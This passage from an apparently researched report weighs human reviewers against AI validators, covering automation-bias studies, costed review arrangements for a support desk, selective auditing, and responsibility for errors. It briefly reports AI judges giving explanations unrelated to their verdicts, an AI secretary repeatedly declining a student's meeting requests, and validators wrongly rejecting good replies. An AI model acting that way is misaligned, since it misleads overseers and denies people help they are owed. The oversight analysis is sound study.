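| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.06 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.28 |

The inexperienced radiologists accepted about 80% of the suggestions whether they were right or wrong, so their review did essentially nothing to separate good suggestions from bad ones. Some of their wrong ratings may have been their own mistakes rather than accepted suggestions, in which case they were slightly better at telling the two apart than this figure implies. Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers planted the errors and built up trust beforehand, so the percentages don't apply directly to a real AI product. The difference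 between the groups shows how much a reviewer's ability to judge the case independently matters.

### Physicians checking AI answers

More recent trials have used answers from language models. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

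Physicians who started with the right answer gave it up in 17 of 48 cases (35%) when the system was wrong. Physicians who started with the wrong answer failed to adopt the system's correct one in 61 of 171 cases (36%). These are the reviewers' false acceptance and false rejection rates in the cases where the system's correctness mattered most. The physicians often misjudged when to trust the system, though they didn't simply defer to it.

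By the same counts, the AI system was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have done better, on average, by accepting every answer than by reviewing them. However, these were exam questions from public benchmarks, which the underlying model may have seen in training. On free-text questions based on newer case reports, the same system with a Llama 4 model was right only 62% of the time, so accepting every answer would be much less attractive.

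Physicians who began with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The samples are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, gives firmer evidence that wrong advice does harm. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and all could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians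 scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%.

If the whole difference in first diagnoses came from the three altered cases, it was about 29 points on those cases. The effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation may be larger, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Because the comparison is with error-free advice, the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

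A trial in ordinary clinics found less sign of deference. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot called PreA assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who didn't, which they take as evidence against direct copying. But the trial is weaker evidence that physicians catch the chatbot's mistakes, because the comparison had no planted errors and a physician who accepted a correct assessment might write the same notes as one who reached it alone.

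### Quick approval and careful review

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is consistent with its experiment, which measured how people respond to one prompt in a long series. An engineer who reads a script before it runs on a database whose contents they know is doing a different task.

Careful reviewers also make mistakes. In METR's study, maintainers who knew their software well rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged. If merging shows that a patch was acceptable, that is a high false rejection rate, whereas people who click through permission prompts mainly make false acceptances.

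Whether reviewers catch a problem depends partly on what they can see. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in the file. Opening the file might reveal a problem that rereading the prompt can't. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than solving the problem alone. In other cases, explanations can increase over-reliance.

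Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and conventional reference sources, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but doesn't eliminate it. Chanda's physicians recorded their own answers first and still abandoned a third of their correct ones when the system was wrong.

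In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. People who have learned to distrust warnings still have no cue to check when the machine gives no warning. In the same experiment, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

Telling people that they are responsible is also not enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found no significant difference when they varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

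## Dividing the work between validator and reviewer

Reviewers miss many errors, but that alone does not justify replacing them with a validator, because oversight involves more than catching errors. A validator generally costs far less than a reviewer, but whether it catches more errors depends on the task.

### Whether the validator catches more

The validator did much better than people on Anthropic's plainly dangerous commands, but it did badly on the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote. The person who typed one of those requests would at least have known what they meant by it.

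Sometimes neither the validator nor the reviewer has enough information to judge well. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file not named in the command. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, reports what changed, and undoes the changes if an AI approver objects. On 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. For commands like these, giving the approver better evidence may matter more than whether the approver is a person or a machine.

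An organisation could also use both a validator and a reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people were stronger, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 compared with people alone.

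Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer adds the most on tasks they could have done well without the validator.

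Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong, but the pattern matches their earlier results. This second comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is often higher partly by luck.

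In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does after seeing a validator's verdict. In the 2026 analysis, results were better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways, but it favours giving the reviewer a different job from the validator's.

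### Whether it costs less

Reading all 9,505 of the support desk's accepted replies at two minutes each takes 317 hours a day, while the validator costs very little to run. Someone still has to measure the validator's errors, but even the 100-hour audit described earlier isn't needed every day.

When output grows faster than the number of reviewers, an organisation may replace much of the reviewers' work without deciding to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had called for twice as many merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

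The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, so it can't show that replacing human review is safe in general.

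Automated review also creates some work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. The survey results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code.

### What oversight includes besides catching errors

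A perfect validator would enforce the desk's 14-day limit on returns in every reply, including replies to customers who bought the product when the limit was 30 days. A customer who objects is disputing the standard, so the validator's accuracy doesn't answer the objection. Someone has to set the standard, hear the objection, stop the system if it is doing harm, and change it. AI can help by sorting complaints or suggesting rules, but someone with authority over the desk has to decide what customers are owed.

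This defeats the argument for removing people from oversight, but it doesn't justify having them approve replies all day. A reviewer who has two minutes per reply and can only accept or reject it doesn't set the standard or change the system either.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions, and argues that this oversight can make matters worse. He argues first that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. He also argues that the reviewer's presence makes a bad system look safe, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected, and that the reviewer may take the blame for the errors.

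Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because, it reasoned, the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have examined whether it was good enough to do so.

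He proposes an alternative he calls institutional oversight, rather than letting algorithms run unsupervised. An agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision at all. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show by experiment that they can, ideally testing laypeople first and then the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council votes on surveillance technology after a public meeting.

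Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. He therefore accepts part of the argument for replacing reviewers, but only after people have decided that the system should be used.

Green is less convincing when he says that an algorithm needing many human overrides should be improved or abandoned. If the desk's validator is reliable about returns but poor on warranties, the desk can send warranty replies to a person and keep the validator for the rest. A private company also has no elected council to consult, but it can still adopt Green's most practical demand: before relying on reviewers, test whether they catch errors. Few organisations seem to be required to do so. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability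 Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard as US policymakers draw up rules for AI in government.

### Four arrangements for the support desk

The desk can use its reviewers in at least four ways. The table assumes that they read replies before they are sent, take two minutes per reply, and never reject a fit one. It also assumes that they catch either 70% of the unfit replies they read, as the radiologists did with cancers in normal work, or 14%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. Neither group was reading support replies, so the rates only illustrate a fairly good reviewer and a poor one.

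| Arrangement | Replies read a day | Hours a day | Unfit replies released if reviewers catch 70% | If they catch 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Approve everything the validator accepts | 9,505 | 317 | 30 | 86 |
| Review rejections only, and release those that look fit | 495 | 16.5 | 220 | 444 |
| Review 475 high-stakes acceptances | 475 | 16 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| Spot-check 300 random acceptances | 300 | 10 | 97.8 | 99.6 |

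Requiring a reviewer to approve every reply prevents the most errors but is hard to justify at the desk's costs. If staff time costs €30 an hour, reading the replies costs €9,505 a day. If each unfit reply costs €18, the better reviewers prevent €1,260 of harm a day and the poor ones €252. The reading pays for itself only if an unfit reply costs more than about €136 with the better reviewers, or €679 with the poor ones.

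Reviewing only the rejections more than doubles the number of unfit replies released. Of the 495 rejected replies, 400 are unfit, and a reviewer who catches 70% of those lets 120 through. Releasing the 95 fit replies saves only €190, while the 120 unfit ones cost €2,160. Reviewers would have to catch more than 97% of the unfit replies to break even, before counting their time. In practice they would probably catch more than 70%, because the validator tends to catch the more obvious mistakes and reviewers know the drafts were rejected. Still, the desk would usually do better to retry or write a new reply, and to read rejected drafts only to measure the validator's accuracy.

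The case for reviewing high-stakes replies is that each error is costly. Suppose 475 accepted replies a day concern safety, such as whether a customer can charge a damaged battery, and five of them are unfit, at a cost of €1,000 each. Reading all 475 costs €475 a day and saves €3,500 with the better reviewers and €700 even with the poor ones. The weak point is selecting which replies to review, since a rule that searches for the word "battery" will miss a customer who writes only that the device smells of burning.

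Spot checks stop about two unfit replies a day at best, but they can help the desk fix the causes of errors. In ten days, the better reviewers would find about 22 unfit replies. If nine of those quote the same outdated refund period, correcting one document could prevent about 40 errors a day without any extra review. The desk should probably combine spot checks with review of high-stakes replies. Together, the two take about 26 hours a day.

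### Telling the reviewer that a reply has passed

These figures assume that reviewers catch the same share of errors whether or not they know the validator's verdict. Seeing "passed" beside each reply may lower that share. Some leniency would be reasonable, since few accepted replies are unfit, but automation bias may also make reviewers read less closely. If this bias halved the better reviewers' catch rate to 35%, requiring their approval for every reply would release 65 unfit replies instead of 30, for the same 317 hours of work.

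Hiding the label does little good if reviewers see only accepted replies, because they soon learn that everything they see has passed. For spot checks, the desk can mix in rejected drafts. For full approval, it could replace "passed" with a statement of what the validator did and didn't check, such as "No abusive language found. Refund terms not checked." This gives the reviewer a separate task, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work.

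### Selective auditing

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide which outputs a person should read. The method needs a confidence score for each output, such as the validator's score for how likely a reply is to be fit. It is designed to keep the share of all errors that no person reviews close to a chosen limit, α. The review happens before the output takes effect, so it counts as approval in this report, despite the word "Auditing" in the title.

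In the simplest version, a person reviews every output whose score is below a threshold. The system selects each output above the threshold for a spot check with a small probability γ. These spot checks are essential because wrong outputs can get high scores. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on questions with images and found that all were overconfident on average, by 10 points for the best-calibrated and almost 60 for the worst.

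The threshold then moves whenever a reviewer finds an error:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (1 − π − α) / π

Here η is the step size, and π is the probability that this output would be reviewed, which is 1 for outputs below the threshold and γ for those above it. The threshold changes only when a reviewer finds an error.

Suppose the desk wants at most 10% of unfit replies to escape review, spot-checks one in twenty of the replies above the threshold, and sets η to 0.01. Each unfit reply found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.001, because review is catching errors there, while each one found in a spot check raises it by 0.17 so that people review more replies. The increase is much larger because each unfit reply found in a spot check represents about twenty above the threshold, most of which nobody saw. The increases and decreases balance when 10% of unfit replies escape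 review.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review differs from α by no more than

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where n is the expected number of errors so far. (The share is itself a ratio of expected numbers, so a single run can stray further.) With 500 unfit replies a day, the desk would be within 2.4 percentage points of its target after ten days. The proof assumes nothing about how good the scores are or whether the generator changes. Poor scores cost reading time instead. If they were useless, people would have to read about 90% of the replies to see 90% of the errors.

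The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. At a base rate of 0.2%, the desk would need 250 days to reach the same precision. A variant for such cases limits unreviewed errors as a share of all outputs and doesn't depend on the number of errors.

They tested three versions of the method on harmful chatbot responses, notes on interview transcripts, and text and image labelling. Error rates mostly stayed close to the target, though two versions slightly exceeded it on a set of responses designed to fool automated judges. The versions needed substantially fewer reviews than random selection, and the most efficient one often came close to the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. In the tests on chatbot responses, 21% and 30% of the outputs were harmful, far more than the desk's 5%, so the desk may not see the same savings.

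The proof also assumes that the reviewer is always right, which is a serious problem because people often miss errors. Suppose the desk's reviewers miss 30% of the unfit replies they read, at every threshold. The steps still balance, because the missed errors are absent from both sides, and the method appears to be on target. But 10% of the unfit replies escape review and reviewers pass another 27%, so 185 of the day's 500 unfit replies reach customers, compared with the 100 that the validator alone would have released.

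The desk can avoid this by letting the validator's rejections stand and using selective auditing only on the replies it accepts. Reviewers can then stop more unfit replies but can't release any that the validator caught. If they see half of the 100 false acceptances and catch 70% of those, the desk releases 65 unfit replies a day.

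## What it means to be accountable for a verdict

However the desk divides the work, some unfit replies will reach customers. Suppose the desk belongs to an online pharmacy. A parent asks how much fever medicine to give a small child, the generator's reply recommends twice the safe dose, and the validator accepts it. The child ends up in hospital, and the parent asks who is responsible. The parent could be asking who caused the harm, whose task it was to prevent it, who owes the family an explanation, who deserves blame, or who should compensate them.

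*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the usual test, under which people cause an outcome if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. Many people pass this test, including the engineer who connected the validator to the mail server, so it can't determine who is to blame. It also fails when two people each do enough to produce the outcome. If a reply needs only one approval and two reviewers both approve it, neither passes the test, because the other's approval would have been enough to send it. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other act been absent.

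A person's role gives them tasks before anything goes wrong. The duty to explain, which philosophers call answerability, arises afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates this duty from blame. A manager who has to answer to the parents may have a justification, which shows that she did nothing wrong, or she may admit the mistake but have an excuse, such as a misprint in the manufacturer's leaflet. Blame is appropriate only if she has neither. Compensation is also separate from blame, because a company can owe money for harm that was nobody's fault. Accountability combines the duties to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences.

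### The dosage case in four versions

The answers change with the way the reply got through. These are moral judgments, and the law may differ.

| Version | Who helped cause the harm | Whose task it was | Who owes an explanation | Who may deserve blame | Who should compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person was involved | Whoever chose automatic release | The manager who decides which replies need approval | The pharmacy | That manager, if the risk was plainly too high | The pharmacy |
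| A reviewer approved it in ten seconds | The reviewer too | The reviewer, and whoever sets her workload | The pharmacy to the parents, the reviewer to the pharmacy | The reviewer if she had more time, her manager if not | The pharmacy |
| A manager had loosened the threshold | The manager, if the old threshold would have stopped the reply | The manager | The pharmacy and the manager | The manager, if she had no good reason or ran no test | The pharmacy |
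| The provider had changed the model without notice | The provider, if the old model would have stopped the reply | The provider to announce changes, the pharmacy to keep checking | Both companies | The provider, and the pharmacy if it never rechecked | The pharmacy first, then the provider repays it |

When no person reviewed a reply about dosage, somebody still decided that such replies could be sent without approval. Even if a wrong dose cost only €1,000, the earlier cost rule would stop any reply with more than a 0.2% chance of being unfit. About 1% of the replies that the validator accepts are unfit, so that decision was a mistake unless dosage replies are much more reliable than the rest.

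How much the reviewer is to blame for spending only ten seconds on the reply depends on why she did. If the pharmacy expects her to clear 2,800 replies in an eight-hour shift, she has only about ten seconds for each. If it allows two minutes per reply and she was chatting, she is much more to blame.

The looser threshold caused the harm only if this reply's score lay between the old threshold and the new one. Otherwise the validator would have accepted the reply anyway. Suppose the manager had moved from the desk's original setting to the lenient one, which releases 175 unfit replies a day instead of 100. If nobody logged the score, the chance that her change made the difference is about 75 in 175, or 43%. Her decision was equally good or bad whatever the score, so it would be odd to let the blame depend entirely on it, though compensation can more reasonably do so.

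The provider's silence excuses the pharmacy only if the pharmacy could not reasonably have noticed the change. Rescoring a stored set of old replies each week might well have revealed it. Baum and colleagues hold that the provider must answer for the technology's failure to carry out reasonable instructions. They add that one party's responsibility does not shrink because another is responsible too.

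### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. His premise is that responsibility requires control, meaning that people know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for what happens when the machine works as specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't.

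One objection to Matthias's premise is that requiring control over the particular harm is too strict. Baum and colleagues distinguish the chance to prevent a harm as it occurs from an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. The pharmacy's manager never saw the dosage reply, but she could have sent all dosage questions to a pharmacist. That earlier chance is enough for her to owe an explanation, even if she took every reasonable precaution, but it is not always enough for blame. Matthias's premise is therefore more convincing about blame than about answerability.

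He argues that the makers of learning machines lose control of them. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, and a machine that keeps learning in use has to make mistakes to improve. In one of his examples, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. The argument only partly fits the desk's validator, which is opaque but doesn't learn in use. The validator stays the same until somebody updates it, so the pharmacy can test it before using it.

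Testing shows roughly how many replies the validator will get wrong, but not which ones. A pharmacy that knows its validator releases 100 unfit replies a day, and keeps it running, has chosen to accept about 36,500 a year. Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote, replying that a statistical fact "is not a guarantee against errors of the machine" and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. He also discusses a lung cancer classifier whose makers tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this meant more false alarms. He thinks it unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a wrong diagnosis, because the classifier's limits are known beforehand.

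His reply is right about individual errors, since an error rate can't show that anyone was at fault for this child's dose. But when a machine's limits are known, responsibility seems to move to whoever decides to use the machine rather than disappear. Thompson makes a similar point about executives, who can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without foreseeing it if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that the harm is either blameless or the fault of people involved earlier, such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

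The objection assumes that the deployer knows the error rate. After reviewing 300 accepted replies, the desk could only place its false acceptance rate between about 5% and 41%. A pharmacy that has never run an audit knows even less, so it can't be said to have accepted a known risk. But its position is worse, because its ignorance results from negligence and doesn't excuse it.

Matthias also argues that people often can't supervise these machines, either because the machine works too fast or has more information than they do, or because supervision costs too much. He calls human verification of every diagnosis a trivial solution, since the cancer classifier is meant for places with no expert available. The pharmacy, by contrast, does have experts, and if it finds its pharmacists' time too expensive for dosage questions, it has made a choice that it can explain and defend. Baum and colleagues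 conclude that there is a duty to postpone deploying systems that nobody can genuinely oversee.

His last premise is that society can't do without learning machines. That may be true of cancer diagnosis in remote areas, but a pharmacy can leave dosage questions out of its automated service.

The objections don't remove every responsibility gap. Suppose the pharmacy tested the validator, had a pharmacist read the reply, and gave her enough time, and both still missed an unusual drug interaction. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias accepts that ordinary accidents can also leave nobody to blame, and that taxation and insurance spread the cost. The philosopher Peter Königs argues that responsibility gaps exist but need not be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that the idea of a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no sense. Much of this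 dispute concerns blame. The parents can get an explanation, a corrected system and compensation without anyone being blamed, though they may still feel that something is missing.

### Too many people, and the person nearest the accident

The dosage case is more likely to have too many candidates for accountability than too few. One person wrote the generator's instructions and left out the dosage table, another set the threshold, a third planned the shifts, and a fourth approved the reply. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say that any of them is morally responsible for the result. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible, and argued for judging each person by what they caused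 and what they could have done differently.

In his later work, Thompson examines the excuses people can make for this. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because the other person could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. "I had no choice" usually means that every option was unpleasant. For example, a manager who can't hire more reviewers can still stop the system from answering dosage questions. But Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more harm than its members' individual faults add up to. Four small, forgivable oversights can together put a child in hospital.

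His remedy is to assign responsibility for the organisation's design in advance. Someone with enough knowledge and independence monitors how the parts fit together and makes or recommends changes, so that if the structure fails again it is clear whom to ask. At the pharmacy, this could be a person who receives the audit results and can tighten the threshold or stop the system, and whose bonus doesn't depend on the number of replies sent. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Braham and van Hees that shows how hard it is to get clear responsibility from a group. In a type of group decision where members rank options on several criteria, the only procedure that avoids both a gap and a "fragmentation" of responsibility lets one member decide.

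Without a clear arrangement for accountability, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because an operator with limited control takes the blame for the whole system's failure.

One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble began. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles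 Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

Elish's other case, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, adds a sudden handover from the autopilot to the pilots. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had mostly monitored automated aircraft had to fly by hand. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of that type, but not yet on this plane. All 228 people on board died, and American news coverage focused on the pilots.

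Operators don't always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation, and blame went to the manufacturer. Elish studies how the press and official reports described a few famous accidents, so she can't show how often operators become crumple zones. The operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, but Elish argues that the mistakes of the people who designed the control room and postponed the repairs received less attention.

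The reviewer who approved the dosage reply in ten seconds is in a similar position. The pharmacy can find out how much of the blame is hers by giving other qualified reviewers the same screen and the same time to check replies, some with wrong doses planted in them. If they also miss most of the wrong doses, punishing her will not make the next parent safer.

### Whether the reviewer is in control

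Meaningful human control is a standard for deciding when people control an automated system well enough to be responsible for it. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set it out in 2018, with autonomous weapons in mind. Baum and colleagues describe the standard as having two conditions. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

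The pharmacy can test tracking by replacing the wrong dose with the right one and seeing whether the reviewer's decision changes. If she approves both, her review adds no control. The inexperienced radiologists described earlier came close to this. A reviewer can also respond to immediate reasons, such as tone and spelling, but lose sight of the broader one, that no child should get an overdose.

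Whether a reviewer meets the tracing condition depends on what she knows. A pharmacist meets it if she has read "Dose not checked" beside the reply and understands that the parents may rightly hold her to account. A temporary worker who believes the validator has already checked the dose doesn't meet it, even if her contract names her as the responsible person. Someone else may meet it instead. But nobody meets it if the engineers know the validator's limits and assume the reviewers are responsible, while the reviewers accept responsibility but overestimate the validator.

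Both conditions can hold in a badly run pharmacy. A manager who understands the risk, wants cheap replies anyway and gets them is in control, so she would deserve blame. The tracking condition also leaves open whether the reasons that count are the sales manager's, which favour a quick answer, or the pharmacist's, which favour a safe one. *Reasons for meaningful human control* argues that the reasons must belong to particular people if tracking is to help settle who is responsible. That would make the standard incompatible with moral theories on which everyone has the same reasons, including many versions of consequentialism.

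Baum and colleagues think people have to control AI agents largely before and after the agents act. A person writes down the agent's purposes, limits and reasons for calling a human, then reads the records and revises the rules. In the pharmacy, a rule that sends every dosage question to a pharmacist may give better control than another approval screen. They warn that this too can become theatre, with documents that nobody uses.

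### Who should answer

Each candidate also has to account for the opposite error, a false rejection. Suppose the generator writes a correct reply about the dose and the validator rejects it because it mentions overdoses. The parents get a message saying the pharmacy can't help, so they guess the dose and give too much. The child is just as ill, but the parents don't know that a correct answer existed and will probably blame themselves.

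The argument for holding the signer accountable is that she had the last chance to stop the reply, and that people are more careful when their name is on the record. Kiener (2022) asks whether people could close a responsibility gap simply by choosing to take responsibility. A signature gives the parents somebody to question. But a reviewer can't repair the validator or pay for a hospital stay, and she may have signed because her job required it. Nobody signs for a rejected draft, so holding the signer accountable leaves nobody accountable for false rejections.

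Only the provider can retrain the model, and it knows when the model has changed, so it should answer for unannounced changes and for false claims about what the validator can do. It usually doesn't know the pharmacy's threshold, who the pharmacy's customers are or what happens after a rejection. If the provider had to answer for every harmful acceptance but never for a rejection, it would have good reason to sell a validator that rejects far too much.

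The deployer chooses the task, the threshold and the number of reviewers, and it profits from the result. It is also the only company the parents know. When a good reply is rejected, the deployer is normally the only party that holds both the discarded draft and the customer's question, but it has little incentive to look at them. Suppose stopping a good reply costs the pharmacy €2 and the customer €7, and releasing a bad one costs €18, including the harm to customers. Counting everyone's losses, the pharmacy should reject a reply when the probability that it is unfit exceeds 9/27, or 33%. If the pharmacy has to cover the €18 but can ignore the customer's €7, its threshold drops to 2/20, or 10%, and it will stop many replies it ought to send.

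The remaining option is to hold several parties responsible, either jointly or strictly (without proof of fault). *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves that, in its mathematical model, this becomes unavoidable once AI agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence each other in a loop. Beyond that point, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individual parties can meet all four of these conditions: parties answer only for what they helped cause, they answer only as far as they could foresee it, at least one party bears more than a trivial share, and the shares cover the whole outcome.

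The proof assumes that responsibility has to be divided. Baum and colleagues reject this, since the pharmacy and the provider can each owe the parents a full explanation. Money is different because a hospital bill of €10,000 needs to be paid only once. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga cite as a precedent, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of the parties, who then settle their shares among themselves.

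In the dosage case, the pharmacy should probably explain and pay first, whether or not it was at fault, and then recover money from the provider if an unannounced change was the cause. The reviewer should explain her decision to the pharmacy and face consequences only for her own carelessness. One weakness is that strict responsibility for acceptances but not rejections would make validators even stricter.

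Even a full duty to explain false rejections does little if nobody asks for an explanation. Baum and colleagues describe answerability as a power that affected people hold. In their example, an AI secretary keeps declining a student's meeting requests until she loses her supervision. The student may demand an explanation even if her supervisor can't reconstruct why the agent declined, but she has to know about the refusals first. The pharmacy could tell customers that an automated check stopped its reply and offer them a pharmacist. It can also audit the rejected drafts and write to customers who should have received one. When a retry succeeds or the customer has gone elsewhere, the only remaining remedy may be to correct the cause.

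### Whether the validator could answer for itself

An AI judge can write a paragraph explaining why it accepted the dosage reply, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. When researchers reversed the criterion in the test described earlier, two judges mostly failed to reverse their verdicts, so any reasons they based on the criterion would have been unreliable. Even an accurate explanation would be only part of accountability. The validator can't decide to stop handling dosage questions, and it has no money to compensate the family. The pharmacy can switch it off, but there is no good evidence that this would be a loss to it or would deter the next validator.

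*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that the state and other outsiders should be able to hold an AI agent accountable if it can do significant harm, either directly or through someone connected with it, such as a known owner. Holding the agent directly accountable makes most sense when it acts across the internet and has no traceable owner. Such an agent might have to keep a deposit, so that victims could be compensated without anyone having to decide whether it deserves blame. The pharmacy's validator, however, has a known owner and a known provider, and naming it as the responsible party would mainly help those two companies avoid the parents' questions.

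## Who the law and professional rules hold responsible

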